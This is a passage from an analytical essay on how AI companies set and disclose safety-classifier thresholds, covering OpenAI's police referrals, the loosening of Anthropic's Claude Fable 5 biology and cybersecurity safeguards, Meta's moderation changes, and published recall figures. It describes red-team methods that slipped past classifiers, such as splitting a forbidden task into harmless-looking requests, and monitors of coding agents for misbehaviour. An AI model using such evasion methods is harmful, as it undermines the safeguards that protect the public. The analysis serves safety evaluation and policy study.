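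But most people who describe shootings to a chatbot are probably much less likely than that to attack. If 10,000 users a year wrote similar things and one of them went on to attack, the chance would be 0.01%. Reporting them all would do about $1 billion of damage and have a one-in-ten chance of stopping one attack. The employees who read the messages may have had good reasons to think this user was far more likely to attack than the average. Outsiders can't tell whether the leaders or the employees judged better without knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed and what became of their owners.

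Even without hindsight, OpenAI could have planned in June for the possibility that a banned user would open another account. eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that the attacker did so, and that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police had named the suspect. If a ban doesn't keep a dangerous user out or alert anyone else, it may do little more than remove the messages from view.

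### How the rule changed in 2026

After the Journal's report, Canadian ministers met OpenAI staff and called the meeting "disappointing". OpenAI then told the government that it would report the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI promised Canadian police a direct contact. In another part of the letter, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. The rule had therefore probably begun to change before the attack, so public anger can't account for all of the change.

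On 28 April, OpenAI published its current rule, which is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording is almost the same as in 2025, but OpenAI has in effect lowered its threshold by requiring less evidence. According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), a user no longer has to spell out a target, a method and a time.

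OpenAI made more than 200 such reports between July and September 2026. On the invented costs above, they would be worthwhile if two or three of them concerned people who would otherwise have attacked. But as Rijo points out, OpenAI didn't say how many led to arrests or charges, how many conversations they were drawn from, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including any of these figures.

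According to the same article, OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's government. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's report may have saved a child's life, or it may have led the authorities to detain an innocent man for almost two months.

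None of these accounts suggests that money or competition influenced the decision in June 2025, and OpenAI's letter refers to users' privacy. Since then, OpenAI has been under pressure to report more. Ministers answer to voters, who seldom hear about wrongful reports but do hear about an attack that OpenAI could have reported. OpenAI's incentives therefore now resemble those of the banks that file too many reports on their customers. Governments can also intervene over a whole model, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5. In the Canadian case, ministers had no power over the threshold and didn't see the evidence until journalists found it, yet they still got a written commitment.

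### A sign-off record

A company can make these decisions easier to check by writing a short record each time it sets or changes a threshold. The example below uses invented figures for the biology classifier with 2 million exchanges a day.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | Help with making or spreading a dangerous pathogen, with 20 borderline examples attached |
| Deliberate blocks | Harmless requests in the safety margin, counted as false blocks and also listed separately |
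| Coverage | The classifier scores 99.6% of exchanges; staff send test requests through every route each week |
| Recall | 484 of 500 held-out attacks caught (96.8%); 95% confidence that true recall is at least 95% |
| False-positive rate | 200 of 10,000 harmless biology exchanges flagged (2.0%; 95% interval 1.7% to 2.3%), or about 40,000 a day |
| Assumed costs | $0.50 per false block and $50 million per miss, with one dangerous request every 10 to 1,000 days |
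| Rejected alternative | 99% recall with 400,000 false blocks a day |
| Approval | The head of safeguards and an executive with no revenue target, both named, with any dissent attached |
| Triggers for review | A new model, a jailbreak that works on most test questions, a 25% change in the flag rate within a week, or 90 days |
| Objections | Any employee, anonymously, to a named board member; any blocked user, through an appeal that a person reads |

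The intervals show how little the company may know. If the recall entry were based on only 20 attacks, the executive who signed would have to accept a very wide interval in writing. The rejected alternative shows what the company gave up, so a later reader can ask whether the tradeoff still makes sense.

Raising a threshold should require both signatures and a fresh test of recall. An engineer on duty should be able to lower it alone in an emergency, provided that the approvers review the change within a few days. This asymmetry would offset the tendency of thresholds to rise as complaints come in. It could also lead to too much blocking if nobody reviewed the emergency changes, so they should expire automatically.

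Companies have a reason to avoid keeping such records. Meta's internal documents about scam ads became some of the most damaging evidence against the company. A lawyer might advise a chatbot company never to put a price on a miss, in which case the company could record a minimum recall instead. The record would be less clear, but the people who approve the threshold would still have to look at the expected number of misses before they signed.

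A similar record could have helped with the Tumbler Ridge account. It would have included the reasons of the employees who wanted to call the police and the name of whoever overruled them. Any sign that the banned user had returned would have been a sensible trigger for reviewing the case. OpenAI would still have had to detect the second account, which its systems failed to do, but it would at least have had a reason to look for one.

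## Changing the threshold after launch: Claude Fable 5 and Meta

Anthropic and Meta have both cut false blocks on services already running and publicly explained why. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with nearly all of biology blocked, then loosened its classifiers in stages. In January 2025, Meta changed the systems that remove posts from Facebook and Instagram. Both companies prominently announced the fall in false blocks, but it is harder to find out what happened to misses, and whether each company raised a threshold, improved a classifier or changed its definition of harm.

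### A launch with nearly all of biology blocked

Earlier Claude models had classifiers for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, it wrote that this might no longer be enough, and it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It worried that well-resourced groups would want help with dangerous research, and the model had become much better at real scientific problems. In one test, models of Fable's class were better than specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic hadn't trained its models for the task. Gene therapists need this skill to design harmless viruses that carry treatments into cells, but it could also help someone design a dangerous one.

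Anthropic had therefore widened its definition of what to block from weapons questions to most of a science, and knew this was too wide. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic's Dianne Penn describes the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Anthropic expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become less common as testing continued. Before most users had tried the safeguards, Anthropic was already planning to loosen them, so later complaints can't be the whole reason it did.

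The launch announcement said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure counts every fallback, including the ones that stopped something dangerous. It is also a share of sessions, not of harmless requests, so it is not the "roughly 5% false-positive rate" that a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took it for. If every session had 20 requests and 5% of sessions contained a fallback, between 0.25% and 5% of requests would fall back, depending on how many fallbacks, from one to twenty, each affected session had.

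The figure limits how many sessions the false blocks could have disrupted, but it doesn't show whose sessions they were. If security researchers accounted for 4% of sessions and hit a fallback in every one, the overall rate could still be below 5%. The practitioner's tests fit this pattern. Legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more often than the team had expected from the published figure, and common terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, often triggered them on their own.

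Other specialists had similar complaints. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, saying that Fable rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security researcher, found that just asking for secure code triggered a block. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the model's system card, called the safeguards "overeager" and attributed this to a focus on avoiding misses.

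The evidence about misses that Anthropic published at launch concerned cyberattacks. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful answers. One partner sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

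The announcement has no comparable results for biology. A classifier that blocks nearly everything in a subject should have recall close to 100% on plainly worded requests, because it only has to detect the subject. Its recall could be lower on disguised requests, where an attacker can hide the subject itself.

### A stricter return in July

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 after researchers reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model worldwide until 1 July.

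Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained to stop the reported technique. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure measures recall on a single kind of attack, which the developers had studied for two weeks. Anthropic gave no number for the extra false blocks.

By Anthropic's account, the new classifier prevented very little harm, since weaker models could do everything Fable had done in the reported bypass. But missing that bypass had cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of Fable sales, starting three days after launch. The company's share of the cost, *s*, was probably far above 100%, and it responded by blocking more than the harm alone would justify.

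The government's worry was still reasonable, because a technique that unlocks a harmless task today may unlock a harmful one after some refinement, and Anthropic had not yet drafted its severity scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic reports that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers were right about the old safeguards, the new ones added little protection.

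Some users didn't realise that they were hitting the extra blocks. The blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that people who tried the returned model thought it had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking group then found that the model was the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Someone who reads only the output of an automated coding session may not see Anthropic's notice of a fallback. A company that counts complaints about its safeguards would miss customers who think the model itself is bad.

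### The August rewrite of the biology rules

By August, flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5, a better model than the one used at launch, but the classifier was still blocking ordinary health questions. On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. People asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork would see far fewer fallbacks, and doctors would get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to Opus 5.

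The work took several weeks. Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on it. It then made new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it "would still generally trigger" for harmful requests and dual-use research.

The change was partly a new definition and partly a new classifier. In Anthropic's diagram of the update, the boundary for blocking moves into what had been the safety margin, and according to the caption, the classifier now distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones more accurately. The threshold may have moved too, but the old and new settings can't be compared because a retrained classifier scores requests differently. A score of 0.5 from the old classifier doesn't indicate the same degree of suspicion as 0.5 from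 the new one. Only the two classifiers' error rates on the same test requests are comparable.

An 85% reduction means that if the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks on a sample of biology traffic, the new one causes 150. If the new classifier catches dual-use requests as reliably as the old one did, at most 150 of the original 1,000 were dual-use. At least 850 of the fallbacks at launch were therefore on questions that Anthropic is now willing to have Fable answer.

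But the calculation assumes that recall did not fall. If the original 1,000 included 200 dual-use or harmful requests, a classifier that now flags 150 must miss at least 50 of them, so its recall on that group has fallen to 75% or less. Users would still see 85% fewer flags. The announcement gives no figure for recall, and "generally" could describe 99% or 90%. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* calls the change "a rewrite, not a removal", which describes the method accurately but doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more harmful requests.

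In August, Anthropic reported an 85% drop in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it wrote that the biology safeguards fire 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 50 of the 1,000 original fallbacks were for dual-use requests that still fall back, an 85% drop in the total would mean that harmless fallbacks fell from 950 to 100, or 89%. Both statements can be true if dual-use requests were a tiny share of the total, and the difference is small here. It would matter more in a subject where correct blocks were common.

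The benefit also went mostly to people who had never needed the strongest model. A patient asking about a blood test would probably have got a good answer from Opus 5, so the harm from a fallback was mainly an annoying notice and perhaps an interrupted conversation. A drug developer might have gained a great deal from Fable, but still couldn't use it for professional research. Anthropic had removed the blocks that were easiest to recognise as mistakes, and left those that prevented more valuable uses to trusted access.

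### Cybersecurity blocks in September and November

Anthropic revised its cybersecurity classifier with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. The announcement says that the new safeguards block "60% fewer false positives" and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because interventions include correct blocks. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and were wrong in 90 cases. If the new ones intervene 40 times and still make the ten correct blocks, false positives have fallen by 67%. If they make only five of the ten, false positives have fallen by 61%, and the classifier misses five more harmful requests with the same number of interventions.

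Part of the drop came from changing what Fable was allowed to do. Fable 5 blocked requests to search source code for flaws, which Fable 5.1 allows, so blocks that were correct under the old rule would be false positives under the new one. Anthropic's announcement doesn't separate the blocks eliminated by the rule change from those eliminated by improvements to the classifier.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) offers evidence that the new rule is sensible. In a test on open-source software, Fable's underlying model, run without safeguards, made some progress in 78.7% of trials. Opus 5, a weaker model that already let anyone search source code for flaws, did so in 79.4%. Making some progress mostly requires finding a flaw, so blocking Fable from this work kept little from an attacker who could use Opus 5. Fable's underlying model was better at turning a flaw into a working attack, with the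 top score on 17 targets compared with 4 for Opus 5, and Anthropic kept blocking Fable from that work.

It also kept blocking searches for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. Defenders normally have the source code of the software they protect and attackers often don't, so a request to search a compiled program is a rough sign that the user may be an attacker. The rule will wrongly block a hospital that wants to check a device whose maker won't share the code, but a classifier can apply it without knowing who the user is.

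Unlike the August update, this one came with a recall result. Anthropic tested the classifiers on harmful examples from the prohibited and high-risk categories, and reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate this evaluation", meaning that they caught essentially everything in it. The result rules out a large loss of recall on examples like those. A saturated test can't show a small loss, though, because two classifiers with full marks may still differ on harder cases. The test also doesn't count the searches that Anthropic had just decided to allow as harmful.

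The company separately measured how often Fable blocked harmless security work. It sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, but still more than Opus 5 did. Users of the older models may have sent different requests from Fable's users. But a sample of Fable's own traffic might have understated the problem, because some security researchers had probably learned not to bring their work to Fable.

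Tests with active attackers are more informative about misses. In one, Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 messages to get help with tasks such as encrypting a victim's files or stealing data. The attacker could see when it was blocked and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Human testers from Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, sent more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours without getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.

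The testers did report 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one, which involved finding and repairing a flaw, was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into smaller requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as asking for a fix and then a test to check that it works. Anthropic's policy allows each of these requests. If harm is judged one request at a time, the classifier missed nothing, even if the pieces together brought an attacker closer to a forbidden result. Allowing more defensive work gives attackers more pieces to choose from, and recall measured on single exchanges won't reflect that.

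Blocks fell again in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing on Claude's chat, coding and office products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

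These reductions compound. Of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch, about 15 would have remained after August and nine after November. Of every 100 cybersecurity interventions under Fable 5's last safeguards, 40 would have remained in September and 16 in November. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and traffic, but they give an idea of the size of the change over five months.

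Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before, but Pogorelec's article gives no recall figure. Even if Anthropic is right, the risk may have grown because the model had become more capable. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, roughly doubled its predecessor's results at finding flaws in the Firefox browser. If a missed request now gives an attacker twice as much help, the company has to halve the miss rate to keep the expected harm the same.

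The September rule was justified partly on the grounds that weaker models were just as good at finding flaws, and the new model weakens that argument. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, and an unnamed security firm found that one in six of the bugs it confirmed had been missed by every other leading model it tried. If Fable 5.2 still lets anyone search source code, an attacker may now find flaws with it that no other public model would find. Defenders can find and fix the same flaws, so the rule may still be right, but it needs a new justification.

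### Meta chooses to catch less

On 7 January 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company had been removing millions of posts a day and that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. He announced that Meta would use its automated systems mainly to look for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would usually wait for a user to report a post. It would also require much more confidence before removing anything.

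Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged that the change was a tradeoff and said, "we're going to catch less bad stuff". He justified it by citing too much censorship and a cultural shift that he saw in the recent American elections. He didn't present it as a way to stop users from leaving.

Meta's announcement combined all three ways to reduce false blocks. Meta raised the threshold by requiring more confidence before it removed a post. It had also started using large language models to double-check some removals before making them, which could make its decisions more accurate. And it rewrote its rules on hateful conduct to permit more statements about immigration and gender, so it stopped counting some posts as harmful.

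Waiting for reports instead reduced the traffic the classifiers acted on. If users report 30% of the bullying they see, a system that acts only on reports has an effective recall of at most 30%, however accurate it is. Reports also arrive after somebody has seen the post, and they may never arrive from a private group whose members all enjoy a cruel joke.

In May 2025 Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. In August it put the reduction at more than 75%, measured weekly. Some of this must have come from removing less. Wired calculated that Meta's removals worldwide, including spam and fake accounts, fell by about a third in the first quarter, from nearly 2.4 billion to about 1.6 billion. At the same error rate, a drop of that size would cut mistakes by a third.

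To halve its mistakes while removing a third less content, Meta would have had to reduce the share of wrong removals from, say, 15% to about 11%. That improvement would explain less than half of the drop in mistakes. The comparison is rough because the removal figure is worldwide and the mistake figure covers only the United States. Meta's third-quarter figures also suggest a small improvement. Meta put the share of correct removals above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, only slightly better than the 80% to 90% implied by Kaplan's estimate.

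Meta has better evidence about its misses than Anthropic does. It estimates *prevalence*, the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content, by having reviewers label a random sample of views. This works because the harm is common. If seven views in 10,000 show bullying, reviewers need to label about 14,000 views to find ten cases, compared with ten million exchanges in the running example.

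Prevalence hardly changed in most categories in the first quarter of 2025. On Facebook, though, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the first rise to a burst of sharing in March, and the second partly to more sharing and partly to its own work to reduce false blocks.

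The increases are small in absolute terms but larger in relative terms. Views of violent content rose by roughly two-fifths. On a service with 100 billion views a day, that would mean about 25 million more views of violent content daily.

Meta reported further rises later in 2025, in nudity and violent content on both platforms and in bullying on Facebook. This time it attributed them largely to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. That is plausible, since reviewers who recognise more violations will find a higher prevalence in the same content. Meta could have tested the explanation by having the newly trained reviewers label some of the previous quarter's views. Without that comparison, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise was real.

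Meta's narrower rules also affect this measure, because reviewers don't count posts that Meta now permits. Steady prevalence of hateful conduct after January 2025 is therefore weak evidence that users didn't see more of the posts Meta used to prohibit.

In February 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the changes could end 97% of Meta's enforcement in the affected areas, because Meta's systems had found nearly all of that content before anyone reported it. The estimate assumed that the systems would stop and that users would not report more. Removals for hateful conduct fell by about 29% in the first quarter, according to Wired, so the estimate was much too high for that category, at least at first.

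The group was still right that Meta could make fewer mistakes simply by looking less. In April 2025, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, said that Meta had announced the changes hastily. It asked the company to study whether relying less on automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries in crisis. A worldwide average can stay flat while prevalence doubles in one small country, where the missed posts may be calls for violence.

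### Why the starting point matters

Anthropic could remove many false blocks at little risk because it had started by blocking almost everything. In the invented biology example used earlier, moving from 100% recall to 99% frees 1.6 million harmless requests a day, while going from 95% to 90% frees only 30,000 and going from 90% to 80% frees 8,000. Loosening the threshold first releases the requests that look most innocent, and few of them are harmful. After several rounds of loosening, the requests still blocked look much more like the dangerous ones.

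The August update was probably in the part of that range where a cut loses little recall. The 60% cut in November came on top of an earlier one, so it required either a substantially better classifier or a larger loss of recall. A better classifier is a credible explanation because Anthropic had been improving its classifiers all year, but a recall figure becomes more necessary with each cut.

Meta's original system was right in 80% to 90% of its removals, so when Meta demanded more confidence, it knowingly let through posts that probably broke its rules. For a rude comment this can be the right choice, because removing someone's legitimate political speech may do more harm than leaving the comment up. But Meta listed fraud as a severe harm and still required 95% certainty before banning an advertiser for it.

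Both cases support the first premise's claim that false blocks are frequent and visible. In Fable's first two months, most biology blocks fell on questions that Anthropic later chose to allow, and users complained at once. The cases provide less evidence of what those blocks cost the companies, because Anthropic never publicly reported losing customers over Fable's safeguards and Meta's users pay nothing.

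The second premise, that misses are hard to see and that other people bear the consequences, doesn't hold for Fable in June. Researchers found the bypass within days, the government acted, and Anthropic bore the consequences. Its false blocks then went up. At Meta, misses were visible in its own quarterly figures, but the people who saw the violent posts bore the harm, and Meta kept its new rules as prevalence rose. Who bore the consequences seems to have mattered more than how visible the misses were.

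Competition is the most likely influence on the later Fable releases. The routing company's founder told Axios that interventions were one reason its users wanted to rely less on Claude, and Anthropic advertised fewer interventions alongside lower prices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces another price cut, of 20%. But Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives as quickly as it could, and even a company with no rivals would have had good reason to let patients ask about their blood tests. The third premise has even less support in Meta's case. Kaplan's praise for X's handling of misleading posts shows that Meta was watching a competitor, but not that it was losing users to one.

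## Disclosing thresholds and checking them from outside

A company that announces 55% fewer blocks could answer most doubts by publishing the classifier's recall before and after the change. OpenAI has published recall figures for some of its classifiers. Other companies publish different error rates, measured on different traffic, so outsiders can rarely compare them.

### OpenAI's system cards

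ChatGPT agent browses the web and runs programs for its users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a cascade that screened all of the agent's traffic for biological threats. A fast classifier picked out content about biology, and a reasoning model then decided whether to block it.

| Stage | Recall | Precision | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% | Text resembling live traffic, with machine-made labels |
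| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% | Hard cases, with labels from biology experts |

OpenAI also published its rule for the first threshold, which was to forward at least 95% of biology-related content. It said it had favoured recall over precision and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

The 84% is the recall of the cascade's second stage alone. If the first stage forwarded 96% of dangerous exchanges, the two stages together would catch about 80%. Recall on ordinary attacks may well have been higher, because the monitor's test included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of it.

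These figures aren't enough to calculate the false-positive rate, which depends on how many harmless examples the test contained. For every 1,000 dangerous examples, the monitor correctly flagged 838 and wrongly flagged about 457 harmless ones. The false-positive rate would be 46% if the test had 1,000 harmless examples for every 1,000 dangerous ones, and 4.6% if it had 10,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar cascade for cybersecurity but gives neither its recall nor its precision. OpenAI did publish recall for a separate monitor that checks the company's own coding agents for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 97.6% of transcripts that staff had rated as severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. There were only 21 of these transcripts, and the monitor classified each one ten times, which tests its consistency but adds no new kinds of misbehaviour. Even a perfect score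 on 21 independent cases would be compatible with a true recall of 84%.

The same card shows how much a threshold can matter. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor scores 3 or 4. On 63 borderline transcripts, the monitor gave a score of 3 or above only 69% of the time, but it gave 2 or above 98.2% of the time. OpenAI also removed categories of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to simulate unanticipated misbehaviour. The monitor then scored 95% of the severe cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3 or above. If reviewers also read everything scored 2, they would see roughly twice the share of severe unanticipated cases, but they would have much more to read. OpenAI says it is building extra stages to pick out the unusual cases.

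In its GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, OpenAI published recall for the whole misuse cascade.

| Recall | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| User's prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Model's answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |

The test mixed borderline cases from live traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators had found, and synthetic examples. OpenAI reported no precision or false-positive rate with the recall figures, so a reader can't tell how many harmless exchanges the cascade blocked to achieve that recall.

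The table also suggests that checking both the prompt and the answer helps less than one might hope, because attacks that get past one check mostly get past the other. This assumes that "overall" counts an exchange as caught if either check flags it, and that both checks covered the same exchanges. Together, the two cybersecurity checks caught 80.6%, less than one point more than the check on answers alone. If their misses were independent, they would have caught 95%.

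OpenAI describes the monitor in the GPT-5.6 card as comparable to GPT-5.5's, for which it had published no recall. It repeated the comparison in September for GPT-6 Astra, in a section that again includes a table of the monitor's performance. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, also covers safeguards. Even close readers of these long documents concentrate on what is new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, tried to skip whatever looked "exactly the way you would expect", which could easily include a two-point fall in recall.

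Some published scores don't show the tradeoff between precision and recall. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* compares classifiers by F1, which combines the two into one number. OpenAI's internal safety reasoner scores 82.8% on one of the report's two test sets. That score could mean a recall of 95% and a precision of 73%, or the reverse, so OpenAI could move the threshold from one balance to the other and report the same F1.

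### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Anthropic's research papers are more informative than its product announcements. Cunningham and colleagues reported the share of live traffic flagged, the number of serious vulnerabilities testers found, and their rule for setting the threshold.

Google DeepMind's Kramár and colleagues published both error rates for their probes, along with the weights they gave to each. Their figures are for research versions, though, and the probes on Gemini may perform differently. xAI's November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1 reported that its filter for users' requests missed 3% of restricted biology requests and none of the restricted chemistry requests. When the testers added prompt injections, the miss rates rose to 20% for biology and 12% for chemistry.

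Meta publishes what it calls enforcement precision, the share of its removals that were correct. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported precision above 90% on Facebook and said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Meta can raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Suppose it removes 1,000 posts and is right about 900. Its precision is 90% no matter how many other violating posts it left up. But its recall, the share of all violating posts that it removed, is 90% if it left up 100 and 10% if it left up 8,100.

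Meta's prevalence estimates fill part of this gap, but outsiders can't combine them with precision to get recall, because prevalence is measured in views and precision in removals. A post that Meta removes before anyone sees it counts as a removal but adds no views.

| System | Rule for the threshold | Evidence on misses | Evidence on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | First stage passes on at least 95% of biology content | Monitor missed 16.2% of hard cases | Precision of 64.7% on the same cases |
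| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | None given with the results | 5.2% missed in biology, 19.4% in cybersecurity | None given with the results |
| Anthropic, final cascade | Refuse 0.1% of *WildChat* | 1 serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of live traffic flagged |
| Google DeepMind, selected probe | Minimise a weighted sum of errors | 8.6% of short attacks missed, 26.3% in longer conversations | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts flagged |
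| Meta, removals | More confidence than before 2025, with no number | Prevalence of violations among views | Precision above 90% on Facebook |

Some companies publish false blocks more readily than misses, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card and xAI's filter test do the reverse. What a company publishes seems to depend on the reader. Companies tell customers about fewer interruptions and tell readers of system cards about attacks stopped. Both groups need both error rates, measured at the same threshold, but only the ChatGPT agent card and Google's paper come close to giving them.

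OpenAI publishes some evidence of how much its safeguards hinder defenders. Under its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which security teams use to confirm that a flaw is real. With the looser safeguards that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI blocks most of this work deliberately, so the gap is a rough measure of its safety margin for that kind of task. Few other published figures measure a safety margin.

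### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that weakened the model's answers to requests about frontier AI research. Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed, but users could not tell when an answer had been weakened.

Anthropic reasoned that a hidden safeguard could be narrower and so cause fewer false positives. An attacker who sees a block knows that the last wording failed and can keep rewording until something works. To stop that, a company also has to block a wide range of similar requests. An attacker who gets a plausible but poor answer may not realise the need to reword, so the company can focus the classifier on the harmful requests.

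This is a real advantage, but each false positive does more harm when the safeguard is hidden. A researcher who is visibly blocked can use another model, while one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend a week on an approach that the full model would have rejected. If that week is worth $5,000 and a visible block costs $1.50, the hidden safeguard has to make about 3,300 times fewer mistakes to do less damage.

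Hiding the safeguard also makes its error rate hard to check. Users can't complain about blocks they don't notice, so Anthropic would have lost much of its usual evidence about false positives. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic would mean 30,000 exchanges a day in the running example. Outside researchers who measure how well a model does AI research could also mistake a weakened answer for the model's best and underestimate how capable and dangerous it was.

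Critics objected to both the secrecy and the limits on research, and Anthropic made the safeguard visible within days. According to Anthropic's argument, the visible version would need a wider margin and wrongly flag more people.

### What attackers could learn from an error rate

Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal safeguards report because the full version contains information that could help attackers. It let the UK's AI Security Institute read its policy text and the monitor's reasoning, and says this access made vulnerabilities easier to find than they would be for a malicious user. An attacker who could see a score for every attempt could keep adjusting the wording until the score fell below the threshold.

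A recall figure reveals much less. If a company says its classifier catches 94.8% of a test set, an attacker learns that roughly one test attack in twenty got through, but not which ones. Publishing figures by subject could still point attackers to the weakest area, for example if recall were 80.6% for cybersecurity and 94.8% for biology. But attackers could also find the weakest area by making a few dozen attempts, so publication probably helps them little.

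OpenAI already accepts a larger risk of this kind. It has released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies text according to a written policy, and says the second stage of its own cascade is similar. Attackers can practise on the open model as often as they like, although they don't have OpenAI's policy text or its specially trained version.

If a company considers even an error rate too sensitive to publish, it can show it to an auditor. The auditor could keep 500 attacks that the company has never seen, send them through the live product, and publish only the number caught. Readers would learn the classifier's recall but nothing about its decision boundary. The company would find the attacks in its logs, so the auditor would need new ones for the next test. The auditor would also have to include harmless requests, because otherwise a classifier that blocked everything would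 get a perfect score.

A company may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. If it published its miss rate, rivals could use the figure in their advertising and plaintiffs could quote it in lawsuits. These concerns are understandable, but they are unrelated to protecting the public from attackers.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring companies to publish error rates. Online services that moderate content by automated means must publish indicators of accuracy and "the possible rate of error". The largest platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. The act doesn't specify which kind of error, so a platform can comply without reporting misses.

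Platforms have often reported the share of automated removals that they reversed after an appeal. That counts only the mistakes that users successfully contested. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 1,000 of the removals are wrong. If 100 of those users appeal and win, the reported error rate is 1%, although the true rate is 10%. The figure also leaves out violating posts that stay up, because their authors have nothing to appeal. The duty also suits platforms that moderate users' posts better than it suits chatbots that write their own answers.

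The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable models more directly. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess severe risks, explain their safeguards in a report to the European Commission's AI Office, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators. This lets the AI Office see evidence that the public can't. But the code lets companies choose how to show that a safeguard works, and it sets no minimum recall.

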